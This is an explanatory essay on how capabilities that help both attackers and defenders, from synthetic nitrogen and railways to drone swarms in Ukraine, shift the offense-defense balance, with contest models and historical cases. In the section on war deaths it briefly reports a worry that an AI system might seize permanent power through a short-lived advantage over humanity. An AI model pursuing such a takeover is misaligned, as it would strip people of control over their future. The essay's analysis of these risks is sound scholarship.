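# When a General Capability Speeds Up Both Helpful and Harmful Actors

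## Why equal help need not cancel out

Factories make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. Farmers use the ammonia as fertilizer, and munitions makers turn it into nitric acid and then into explosives. The invention of this process therefore increased the supply of both food and shells.

Many other advances help opposing efforts at once. Railways carry both invading and defending armies, computers help both thieves and security staff, and artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up both the work that creates a danger and the work that reduces it. Such help sometimes cancels out. But equal help can also favor one side, and even when it doesn't change the odds, it can change how much damage the two sides do.

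### Fertilizer and explosives

Crops need nitrogen, but most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up over 78% of the air. Before the First World War, farmers and explosives makers both depended heavily on saltpetre, a nitrate from Chile's deserts. The German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on ammonia synthesis in October 1908, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF brought the process to industrial scale. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, dates the first factory production to 9 September 1913, at twenty tons a day for fertilizer.

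*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimates that the Haber-Bosch process was feeding 44% of the world's people by 2000 and 48% by 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) puts the usual range of estimates at 40–50%, and Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* puts the figure at 3.8 billion people, half of humanity.

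Nobody can count these people directly, so each estimate compares the real harvest with a hypothetical one without the fertilizer, based on an assumption about what farmers would have done instead. Erisman assumes that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Our World in Data considers two substitutes and doubts both. Farmers could have grown more peas and beans, which draw nitrogen from the air, but in late nineteenth-century Western Europe these crops typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. They could also have spread more manure, but manure mostly returns nitrogen that the fields had already supplied. If this is right, billions of people came to depend on factory-made nitrogen, though not necessarily on nitrogen made by Haber's process.

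The figures for war deaths rest on a much weaker comparison. Erisman links the process to 100–150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century, because it became the foundation of the world's ammunition supply. Erisman takes this number from a historical atlas and does not subtract the people who would have died in the same wars from explosives made another way. The subtraction could be large, because Britain and its allies relied on Chilean nitrate throughout the First World War, as Travis points out, so their shells did not depend on the Haber process.

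Germany is the harder case. In 1913 it got about half of its nitrogen from Chile and less than 2% from the new process. The British navy cut off the Chilean supply in December 1914, and the German government then paid for a massive expansion of ammonia production. Erisman concludes that the process prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory. In *Arsenal Of Chemistry*, an undergraduate history journal article, O'Connor (2014) attributes nearly half of all German munitions to the process and argues that the war effort would have collapsed without it. Science in School's *Experiments in integrity* repeats a belief that the process prolonged the war by at least eighteen months.

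A figure like that depends on what Germany would have done without Haber-Bosch. Its alternative was the cyanamide process, in which hot calcium carbide absorbs nitrogen and steam then releases ammonia from the product. Travis finds that German munitions relied heavily on cyanamide works early in the war, and that Haber-Bosch became prominent only from 1916. By the end of the war, cyanamide output was close to 600,000 tons a year, about twenty times the pre-war level. That output contained roughly 120,000 tons of nitrogen, compared with something like 195,000 tons in the ammonia from the Haber-Bosch plants. Without Haber-Bosch, Germany would probably have built still more cyanamide works, but it is doubtful that it could have built enough, because they needed enormous amounts of electricity. Haber-Bosch very likely helped Germany to keep fighting, but any estimate of how many months it added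 is a guess.

So the verdict on synthetic nitrogen depends on the world one sets beside the real one. Against a century in which nobody learned to fix nitrogen on a large scale, the food dominates. Against a century that relied on cyanamide, both the food and the shells would probably have cost more, and neither effect is as large as the headline numbers. One can also imagine a delay. Other chemists were not far behind: Travis recounts that Henri Le Châtelier filed a patent on ammonia synthesis in 1901 and gave up when his apparatus exploded. Had somebody else succeeded in 1920, say, the world would have kept most of the food, since most of the extra people came after 1950, and Germany would have fought the war without the process. On that comparison, Haber's early success looks much worse. (Even this is too simple, because the war also paid for factories that could make fertilizer afterwards.)

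Pollution complicates every version. According to Erisman, farming used about 100 million tons of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, while people consumed only 17 million tons in their food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water. Erisman questions how beneficial the consequences are on balance.

### General capability, net sign and equal speed-up

A general capability is a technology or skill that many actors can use for many ends. Economists use the narrower term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Synthetic nitrogen may not meet that standard, but it is still a general capability because both farmers and armies could use it.

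The net sign of an advance is whether its total effect is positive or negative, compared with what would have happened without it. The nitrogen case shows that "without it" can mean several things, and the sign may depend on which one is meant.

An equal speed-up multiplies the effectiveness of both sides' effort by the same factor. If a new tool lets both attackers and defenders do twice as much in an hour, the factor is two. Real advances are rarely this even, but the equal case is the place to start because any shift in the odds must come from how the contest works, not from one side having a better tool.

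### Two formulas for a contest

A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from the effort each side puts in. Economists apply such formulas to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying. "Success" can mean the chance of winning outright or the share of the prize that the attacker gets. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. Write A for the attacker's effort and D for the defender's. The simplest version of the ratio form is:

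attacker's success = A / (A + D)

With A = 1 and D = 2, the attacker's success is 1/3. Doubling both efforts gives 2/(2 + 4), which is still 1/3. Any common factor cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

In the difference form, only the gap between the efforts matters:

attacker's success = 1 / (1 + exp(D − A))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. With A = 1 and D = 2, the gap is 1 and the attacker's chance of success is about 0.27. Doubling both efforts widens the gap to 2 and cuts that chance by more than half, to about 0.12, even though both sides got the same help.

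| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, D = 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Both doubled: A = 2, D = 4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| One unit added to both: A = 2, D = 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

In the difference form, an equal speed-up widens the lead of whichever side is already ahead, attacker or defender. If an attacker starts ahead, with A = 2 and D = 1, doubling both efforts raises the attacker's success from 0.73 to 0.88. If the two sides are evenly matched, doubling changes nothing. The size of the effect depends on the units of effort. Hirshleifer multiplies the gap by a constant, k, which is 1 in the example above. If k were 0.1, the same doubling would lower the weaker attacker's success only from about 0.48 to 0.45.

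The last two rows of the table show how the formulas differ. Multiplying both efforts by the same number changes nothing in the ratio form, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing in the difference form. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that these properties can serve as starting assumptions. One can derive either formula by adding the right condition to a set of general conditions for contest functions that Skaperdas published in 1996. The ratio form is therefore no evidence that equal help cancels out, because anyone who adopts it has already assumed that it does.

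The better formula depends on the conflict. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He prefers the difference form where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired and distracted. He also argues from military experience that an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The difference form is steepest exactly at equality, while the ratio form is always steepest somewhere short of it. In Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which Hirshleifer cites, the steepest point is generally close to equal forces. This gives some support to the difference form for land battles, but it is little evidence about computer security or disease.

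Ordinary talk about the offense-defense balance involves a similar assumption. The balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given kind of conflict and set of actors. Suppose an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. One common definition would put the balance at 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this ratio also implies that an attacker would need $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million. They instead assume no particular relationship between the two amounts, which allows for patterns such as OD-scaling, in which growth on both sides first favors the attacker and later the defender.

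Harm also depends on how many attempts attackers make and how much damage each success does. Suppose attackers make thirty attempts a year and succeed one time in three, so ten succeed. If a better tool lets them make sixty attempts, twenty succeed at the same odds. If each success also does twice the damage, the yearly harm quadruples.

An equal speed-up can even start a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two evenly matched sides can compete for a prize worth 100, under the difference form with k = 0.04. If neither makes any effort, they share the prize. The first small unit of effort would bring an expected gain of kV/4, where V is the value of the prize. That gain is 1, which equals the cost of the effort, so neither side has a reason to begin. If both sides' effort became twice as effective, which has the same effect as doubling k, the first unit would bring a gain of 2 and still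 cost 1. Each side would then have a reason to fight, even though they would still be evenly matched. Hirshleifer does not take this last step, but it follows from his formula.

### When protection comes later

The formulas leave out time. Often the harmful use of a technology comes first and the protection follows, and people are exposed in between.

Suppose a harmful technology arrives in year 10. Protection against it takes 8 years of research and then 4 years of adoption, so it is in place in year 12, leaving a gap of 2 years without protection. If everything goes twice as fast, the harmful technology arrives in year 5 and the protection in year 6, so the gap falls to 1 year.

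But suppose that adoption still takes 4 years, because people have to install, approve or pay for the protection at the old pace. The harmful technology arrives in year 5 as before. The protection needs 4 years of research and 4 of adoption, so it is in place in year 8. The gap has grown to 3 years, even though research went twice as fast on both sides. If research goes s times as fast, the gap is 4 − 2/s years, which grows toward 4 years as research gets faster.

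Adoption in this example is a bottleneck, a step that does not get faster when the rest of the work does. Harmful technologies can have bottlenecks too. If 3 of the original 10 years went into building a plant, and construction could not be sped up, doubling the speed of research would bring the harmful technology in year 6.5 and shrink the gap to 1.5 years. German explosives production had such a bottleneck. Ammonia alone was not enough, and BASF began making the necessary concentrated nitric acid only in May 1915.

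A shorter gap may be no safer if attackers also work twice as fast, because they can then fit as many attacks into one year as they used to fit into two. The gain from shortening the gap is clearest for state risk, which builds up for as long as the world remains in a given condition. It is less clear for transition risk, which comes from making a particular change, however quickly.

### Five questions for each case

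The net sign of a general capability turns largely on five questions.

1. Who gains more from the advance? Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form in which each side's effort has its own weight. If a new tool triples the attacker's effectiveness and only doubles the defender's, the attacker who began at 1/3 rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

2. Can defense reach saturation, the point at which a defender covers nearly every place or flaw an attacker could use? If the number of flaws is limited, better searching on both sides eventually leaves the attacker with little to find. If new flaws appear as fast as defenders fix old ones, that point may never come.

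3. Which bottlenecks remain, and on whose side?

4. Which side moves first? Defenders who get a tool some months before attackers can use the time to prepare. Attackers who get it first may meet no protection at all, even if the tool would favor defense once everyone had it.

5. Are the losses reversible? A bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore its files from a backup. Nobody can bring back the dead, so a short period in which attackers have the advantage may do more harm than a long period of strong defense can make up for.

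## Railways and machine guns before 1914

In a memorandum of March 1903, W. G. Nicholson of the British army asked what would happen if Britain and Russia each built a railway to Seistan, a district near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A British line alone would help to defend India, and a Russian line alone would help Russia to threaten it. If both countries built, Nicholson wrote, the advantages might "neutralize each other", and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He favored building anyway, because the worst outcome would be for Russia to have the only railway. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the memorandum and notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

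Nicholson assumed that equal help to both sides cancels out. The First World War tested that assumption on a far larger scale, because by 1914 all the main armies had railways, fast-firing rifles and machine guns. The war is also the standard case for offense-defense theory, which holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy or when leaders believe it is. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) complains that political scientists drew much of the theory from this one war and then tested it on the same war.

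### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Two states that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is mild when defense has the advantage. He divides the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If the amount is well under a dollar, an arms race tends to die down, because each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it. The second is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces it already has. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a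 war that neither side wanted.

The dilemma also depends on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If forts and fixed guns are enough for protection, a state can buy them without threatening its neighbors. Peaceful states can then recognize each other, get some warning when a neighbor starts buying weapons for an attack, and perhaps agree to ban such weapons. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which hampered any army crossing the border by train, including Russia's own.

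Few weapons or fortifications are clearly offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles cannot occupy a country, but Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973. Even a fort can help an aggressor by guarding one frontier while the army attacks across another. Jervis concludes that for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and the First World War, nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces and strategies in Europe.

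### Why easy conquest makes war likelier

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten ways easy conquest leads to war. Some involve greed, since an attacker loses less and succeeds more often. Others involve fear. A state with weak borders wants wider ones, and it fiercely resists a neighbor's small gains because the neighbor can use them to make larger ones.

Easy conquest also gives states more to gain by attacking first. Suppose one state has twice its rival's forces, and a surprise attack by the rival would reverse the ratio. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the attack changes little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If conquest takes only 1.5 to one, the attack lets the rival conquer a state that could otherwise have conquered it. By the same arithmetic, easy conquest gives a state that expects to fall behind in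 a few years more reason to fight now.

Diplomacy also suffers, because governments keep their plans more secret, break agreements more readily, and present each other with steps already taken that they cannot reverse without losing face. They arm faster and buy more offensive forces, which makes conquest easier still. According to Van Evera, a false belief that conquest is easy has all the same effects as conquest actually being easy.

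Testing these claims requires a way to measure the balance between offense and defense. Sean Lynn-Jones in 1995, and Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in 1998, proposed the cost ratio that gave 3:1 in the earlier example. Glaser and Kaufmann apply it to a particular pair of states and to a whole war, and they assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can. This avoids labeling each weapon as offensive or defensive, but someone still has to estimate the ratio before the fighting. Fearon prefers to judge from the wars themselves. He infers that defense had the advantage if wars in a period were long and indecisive, and that offense did if they were short and decisive. His method needs several decades of wars, so a government cannot use it to predict what the next war will be like.

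### What railways did

Railways let an attacker move a very large army to the frontier very quickly. In August 1914 Germany moved about three million men in roughly two weeks, using some 11,000 trains. General Joseph Joffre had argued in 1913 that France needed a larger standing army because its reservists would take three to four weeks to mobilize, and by then the outcome would be decided.

Once an invading army crossed the frontier, railways helped the defender more than the invader. Van Evera explains that invaders could not use the defender's lines, because gauges differed and retreating troops destroyed the track, while the defender could still send men by train to any point under attack. France, Belgium and Germany shared a gauge, so in the west the demolitions mattered more. Both sides had good railways in September 1914, but German soldiers reached the river Marne after weeks of marching,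 while Joffre brought troops across France by rail to meet them.

Earlier wars had suggested the opposite. Prussia used railways to assemble its armies against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and won quickly both times. Fearon argues that people who call this an "offensive advantage" confuse a gain in one state's power with a change in the offense-defense balance. A state that learns to use a technology before its rivals gains power over them whether it attacks or defends. The balance changes only if attacking becomes more attractive compared with defending. Prussia had a lead over its rivals in these wars, but they had caught up by 1914.

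Railways also put pressure on governments in a crisis. Jervis writes that both sides expected whoever moved first to get far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilization. Trains had sped up mobilization but not negotiation, which became the bottleneck. Historians dispute how much this mattered in July 1914, and have challenged the older account that railway timetables caused an accidental war.

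### What firepower did

A defender in a trench fires from cover at attackers who have to cross open ground. Faster-firing rifles and machine guns made that crossing deadlier, and barbed wire slowed it. Attackers who took a trench then had to bring guns and supplies forward over broken ground, while the defender's reserves arrived by train.

Artillery helped both attackers and defenders. German heavy howitzers destroyed the Belgian forts at Liège in August 1914, but defenders could tell from a long bombardment where an attack was coming. Van Evera notes that a mass army also helps an attacker who can sweep past border forts, but that armies on the western front grew big enough to saturate the whole frontier, which left no flank to go around.

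On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army had about 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing, of whom more than 19,000 died. When the battle ended four and a half months later, the Allies had advanced about six miles.

Strong defenses did not always help the country that was attacked. Germany overran most of Belgium and part of northern France in the first weeks of the war, before continuous trench lines existed. Its troops then dug in, and the same machine guns and barbed wire made them very hard to drive out, as Jervis observes. An aggressor that moves before the defenses are ready can then use them to keep the territory it has taken.

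### What general staffs believed

Most generals knew that firepower had improved, but thought that soldiers with enough dash and morale could overcome it. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) describes this as the dominant military view among the great powers and connects it to their alliances. A state could not safely wait if an ally might fall within weeks, so each power tied itself more closely to its allies and took a harder line against their enemies. France adopted a highly offensive war plan, Plan XVII, in 1913. Van Evera calls the whole outlook a "cult of the offensive".

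Part of the reason was that the wars people remembered were Prussia's short ones. According to Jervis, most decision makers thought the next war would kill few people and cost little money. One of the exceptions was the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who feared the consequences.

Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbor, and when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. On land, where people believed that attackers had the advantage, countries rushed to strike first. Jervis thinks that if governments had known how strong defense was on land, their soldiers would have run for their own trenches, and no country would have gone to war for fear that another would strike first. He adds that war might have broken out anyway.

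### Testing the theory on other wars

Van Evera compares eight periods of European history. His ratings, simplified here, combine military technology with geography, politics and alliances. "Easy" means conquest was easier than usual, since he thinks it is almost never easier than defense.

| Period | Conquest in fact | Conquest as leaders saw it | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
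| 1792–1815 | Easy | Easy | High |
| 1815–56 | Hard | Hard | Low |
| 1856–71 | Easy | Easy | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Hard | Hard | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Hard | Easy | High |
| 1919–45 | Easy | Easy | High |
| 1945–1990s | Hard | Hard | Low |

Van Evera's ratings of how easy conquest was and how easy people believed it was differ in only one row, the one that contains the First World War, and the amount of war there matches the belief. But he made the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened. He also counts diplomacy, rating conquest as easy in 1856–71 largely because Britain and Russia were unwilling to stop aggressors. On military factors alone, he rates it medium. Fearon had objected to an earlier version of this method. If "defense" includes governments working to prevent aggression, the claim that defense brings peace is close to saying that governments at peace are trying to avoid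 war.

Fearon's own test, which leaves out diplomacy, gives a nearly opposite result. Great powers fought each other less often when offense was stronger. From 1648 to 1789, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, there were 20 wars with great powers on both sides, or 0.14 a year. From 1815 to 1913, when wars were short and decisive, there were four, or 0.04 a year. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the earlier period and less than ten months in the later one. But four wars is a small number, and much else changed in Europe between the two periods. Fearon also reports evidence on the other side. Distance generally helps a defender, and 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 involved countries that bordered each other or lay within 150 miles by water.

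Fearon argues that a stronger offense might discourage war by making it a bigger gamble. Suppose a state values a share x of its region's territory at √x, so that it cares more about avoiding elimination than about taking everything. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, the same as holding 25% of the territory for certain. Two such states would both prefer peace to war under any division between 25–75 and 75–25. Now add a third equally likely result, a stalemate that leaves the state with half the territory. The expected value of war rises to 0.57, the same as holding 32% for certain, and the range of divisions that both states prefer to war shrinks to between 32–68 and 68–32. The range shrinks because a war that may well end in stalemate is safer to start. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who ever gave a strong offense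 as a reason for caution.

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examines four cases of military technology: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. A common version of offense-defense theory says that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, so railways and tanks should favor offense. Railways did not do so in 1914, and tanks may not have in 1940, since a well-placed French tank reserve might have cut off the German breakthrough. Lieber accepts that technology sometimes favors offense or defense, but concludes that leaders' beliefs about which it favors have little effect on the likelihood of war. In a later book, *War and the Engineers*, he draws on newly opened First World War archives and argues that power politics matters more than technology.

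Van Evera's case rests more on what leaders believed about attack and defense than on which was actually stronger. If German leaders expected a long and costly war and chose it anyway, the cult of the offensive explains much less. The 1930s further complicate his case, because Britain and France then believed in defense, and Van Evera himself thinks this made them slower to resist Hitler.

### The 1918 offensives

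On 21 March 1918 Germany attacked the British line in northern France. The defenders had machine guns, wire and artillery, as they had for years, and Germany had very few tanks. Yet in about two weeks the Germans advanced up to 40 miles, several times as far as the Allies had advanced in months on the Somme. They used a short, intense bombardment, then sent small groups of infantry around strongpoints, leaving those for later troops.

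In *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory*, Biddle (2001) argues that how armies use their forces affects the offense-defense balance more than their weapons do. Attackers can survive modern firepower if they spread out, use cover, and move while supporting fire keeps the defenders under cover. Defenders can survive such an attack if they hold a deep zone instead of a single line, give up some ground, and keep reserves for a counterattack. Germany had worked on both problems, and a US Army study by the Combat Studies Institute (1981) covers its elastic defense in depth and its offensive tactics of 1918.

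The March attack is good evidence that weapons alone did not cause the deadlock. It is weaker evidence that tactics decided the result, because Russia's exit from the war had freed German divisions for the west, and the British line was thin where the main attack came. The breakthrough also did not win the war. The German infantry outran its guns and supplies, Allied reserves arrived, and Germany had lost about 240,000 men by early April. *Tactical Studies, No. 1*, by the Historical Section, General Staff, recounts that the German army was on the defensive from 18 July.

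Biddle's book *Military Power* extends the argument to the Gulf War of 1991. American weapons were devastating partly because Iraqi forces were exposed and poorly concealed, and the same weapons would have done much less damage against a skilled army. The book also explains why many armies do not adopt better methods. Defense in depth, for instance, means giving up territory, and a dictator may not trust junior officers to act on their own.

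Defenders of the theory have two replies. Glaser and Kaufmann's measure already assumes that both sides use their forces well, so bad tactics do not count against it. Others include tactics in the balance, along with weapons and terrain. The first reply, however, describes a contest between ideal armies, which may differ from the armies that fight. The second makes the theory harder to refute, but it also means that nobody can judge how a new weapon affects the balance without knowing how people will learn to use it, which the general staffs did not know in 1914.

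### Can easier conquest leave states better off?

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states do best when defense is very strong, worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, and somewhat better again when offense is very strong. This differs from the earlier arguments, which treat a strong offense as bad, except for Fearon's point about risk.

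In the simplest version of their model, two identical states each have resources worth 1 a year and spend an amount a on arms. In peace they split disputed benefits worth v. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army:

value of peace = (1 − a + v/2) / (1 − δ)

value of war = 1 − a + p × w / (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance of winning, w is what the winner gains each year after paying for the war, and δ, which is below 1, is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. Suppose, for example, that v = 0.4, w = 1.55 and δ = 0.9. If each state spends 0.2 on arms, peace is worth 10 and a war with even odds is worth 8.55. If each must spend 0.5 to deter an attack, peace is worth 7 and the war 8.25, so a war that ends the rivalry can be better than an expensive peace.

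In the fuller model, states choose how much to arm. As attack gets easier, they must spend more on arms to deter it, so peace gets worse until it breaks down. After that, making attack even easier makes war cheaper. Arms make the most difference when attack and defense are evenly matched, and less when the attacker is almost certain to win. Wars are also more likely to end after a few operations. Bressler and colleagues cite the state of Qin's nine-year conquest of its rivals in China, which ended more than two centuries of war.

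The result depends heavily on how welfare is defined. In the model, welfare is the average prospect of two states before either knows which will disappear, and it includes the winner's pleasure in ruling the loser. The people of the losing state might not accept that definition. The states in the model also know the true balance between offense and defense, but Bressler and colleagues warn that real leaders have often overrated offense, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914, and started long wars that they expected to be short.

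### What war deaths can show

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looks at annual war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a great deal but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940. Tabarrok infers that even technological revolutions seldom upset the balance between offense and defense, and that AI probably won't either.

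O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths do not measure the balance. Strong offense may bring more wars, but strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in 1914–18. Fearon's figures support this objection. Between his two periods the typical war became much shorter, which suggests a large shift toward offense, and average battle deaths in wars involving a great power fell from 152,000 to 38,620. Over the longer run, wars between great powers have become rarer but bloodier on average, and two large, opposite changes like these can produce a flat trend in deaths.

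O'Keefe suggests using territory instead, and notes that four states now control about 30% of the world's land. That measure also has problems, because the number of independent states has risen sharply since 1945 as empires broke up. O'Keefe also finds that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter replies that the wars of the 1600s may have been just as destructive for the countries in them, and that the world wars stand out because so many countries fought at once.

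Even a stable average would be little comfort to people who lost everything during a brief imbalance. O'Keefe worries that an AI system might need an advantage over humanity only once, and only for long enough to take power permanently.

Tabarrok argues that stability comes from attackers also being defenders. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, so it needs both offensive and defensive technology, as Germany did in 1914. This is plausible for states that want territory, but several of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that it fails for someone who only wants to destroy and has nothing to protect.

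## Larger armies and cheap drones

The size of the armies, as well as their weapons, contributed to the deadlock on the western front. In 1960 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a minimum density of troops along a front, below which an attacker can mass against a weak point and break through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model what happens when both sides' forces grow together. Their model predicts that growth helps first the attacker and then the defender, a pattern called OD-scaling.

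### A front with ten points

In the model, the defender keeps most of its troops close to the border, so an attacker has to break through somewhere to advance. The measure of the attacker's success is the size of the force that gets through, because a larger force can usually take more territory and hit more of the remaining defenders from the side and rear.

Because defenders fight from cover, attackers must outnumber them at the point of attack, by three to one according to a longstanding rule of thumb. Only so many troops can usefully gather in one place before they get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery.

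Garfinkel and Dafoe then add four simplifying assumptions. Attackers must destroy every defender at a point on the front to get through it, and their losses there are proportional to the number of defenders. All points are alike. No reinforcements arrive during a battle. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, and both sides deploy as well as they can given that.

Under these assumptions, the defender does best to spread its troops evenly, and the attacker does best to pack as many as will fit into a few points. Suppose the front has 10 points, each point holds at most 1 unit of troops per side, and a breakthrough requires a ratio of two to one. If each side has 2 units, the defender puts 0.2 at every point. The attacker puts 1 unit at each of two points and loses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at each, which leaves it with 0.6 at each of the two, or 1.2 in all.

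| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Total that gets through | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Impossible |

Growth from 1 unit to 2 on each side helps the attacker, and growth from 3 to 5 helps the defender. With 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point. The attacker would need more than 1 unit at any one point to break through, and that many cannot fit there, however large the army is.

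A single ratio cannot describe the balance here. In the last column, to get 1 unit through, an attacker needs 1.4 times the defender's force when the defender has 1 unit, 0.9 times when it has 2, and 1.25 times when it has 4.

The pattern also depends on how success is measured. The share of the attacking force that gets through falls steadily as both sides grow, from 80% with 1 unit on each side to 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. By that measure, growth never helps the attacker in this table. The total number of troops that get through matters more than the share if a breakthrough needs a certain number to achieve anything, as it usually does in an invasion.

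### Gaps and saturation

While forces are small, an attacker can use surprise to be far stronger than the defender at a few points, and a larger army lets it do this at more points. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation." But only so much force fits at each point, so as the defender approaches saturation, the attacker can no longer be much stronger anywhere, and the defender's advantage of fighting from cover decides the battle. In the model, saturation comes when the defender's force equals the number of points times the maximum force at each, divided by the ratio needed to break through. With 10 points, a maximum force of 1 at each, and a ratio of 2, that is 10 × 1 / 2 = 5.

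Garfinkel and Dafoe give the gap in the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border, as an example. France did not extend the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. That assumes France would have spent the extra money on closing the gap.

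The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 illustrate both mechanisms. A long Allied deception campaign forced the German army to spread its troops among many possible landing sites. This made the Allies much stronger where they landed, although some beaches were so crowded that troops got in each other's way. If both sides had had far larger forces, Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily. The Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland if both forces had been far smaller.

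Real battles don't meet the model's assumptions. The clearest example is the arrival of reserves, who came by rail in the First World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern still holds when the model allows for reinforcements and more realistic losses. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern.

### Missiles and drone swarms

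The same reasoning applies to any conflict in which an attacker can choose among many ways in, including software with many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

- Where the defender provides as much cover as possible, almost nothing gets through.
- With enough investment, the defender can provide that much cover everywhere.
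- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is much stronger than the defender in at least one place.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Suppose a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles and divides them evenly. In a standard model, the expected number of hits is:

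hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. If P is 0.7 and Q is 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 3 hits on average. A hundred against a hundred produce 30, enough to sink the ship even though the interception rate is the same.

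Growth on both sides would stop favoring the attacker only if the defender's interceptors were packed so densely that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely because the interceptors would interfere with each other, so they expect growth to keep favoring the attacker.

Drones that defend against other drones might do better. They can hover, coordinate their movements, and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation by defensive drones plausible but far from certain. When they wrote in 2019, attacks by large armed swarms were still speculative.

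### The front line in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have acquired cheap drones in huge numbers, which makes the war a useful but imperfect test of the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that adds to the forces in a contest from technology that changes how the contest works, and drones have done both. An operator can send a small explosive drone to any point within several kilometers, so a few soldiers can cover ground that used to require many. Drones also make it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for an attack. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that cheap drones in large numbers challenge the old principle of concentrating force.

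In the ten-point example, this would lower the number of troops that can usefully gather at a point. If the limit fell from 1 unit to 0.5, the defender would need 2.5 units instead of 5 to saturate the front.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization, estimates that Russian forces seized or consolidated 196 square kilometers in November 2026. *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Ukrainian advances elsewhere cut the net gain to under 20 square kilometers. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated more than a third of the captured area. From March to November, Russia had a net loss of about 300 square kilometers, roughly 0.05% of Ukraine's area.

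Another monitoring organization, Black Bird Group, estimates that the area under Russian control shrank by 88 square kilometers in November (Kostenko, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The two estimates differ on which side gained ground, but the gap between them equals a strip about 100 meters wide along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers.

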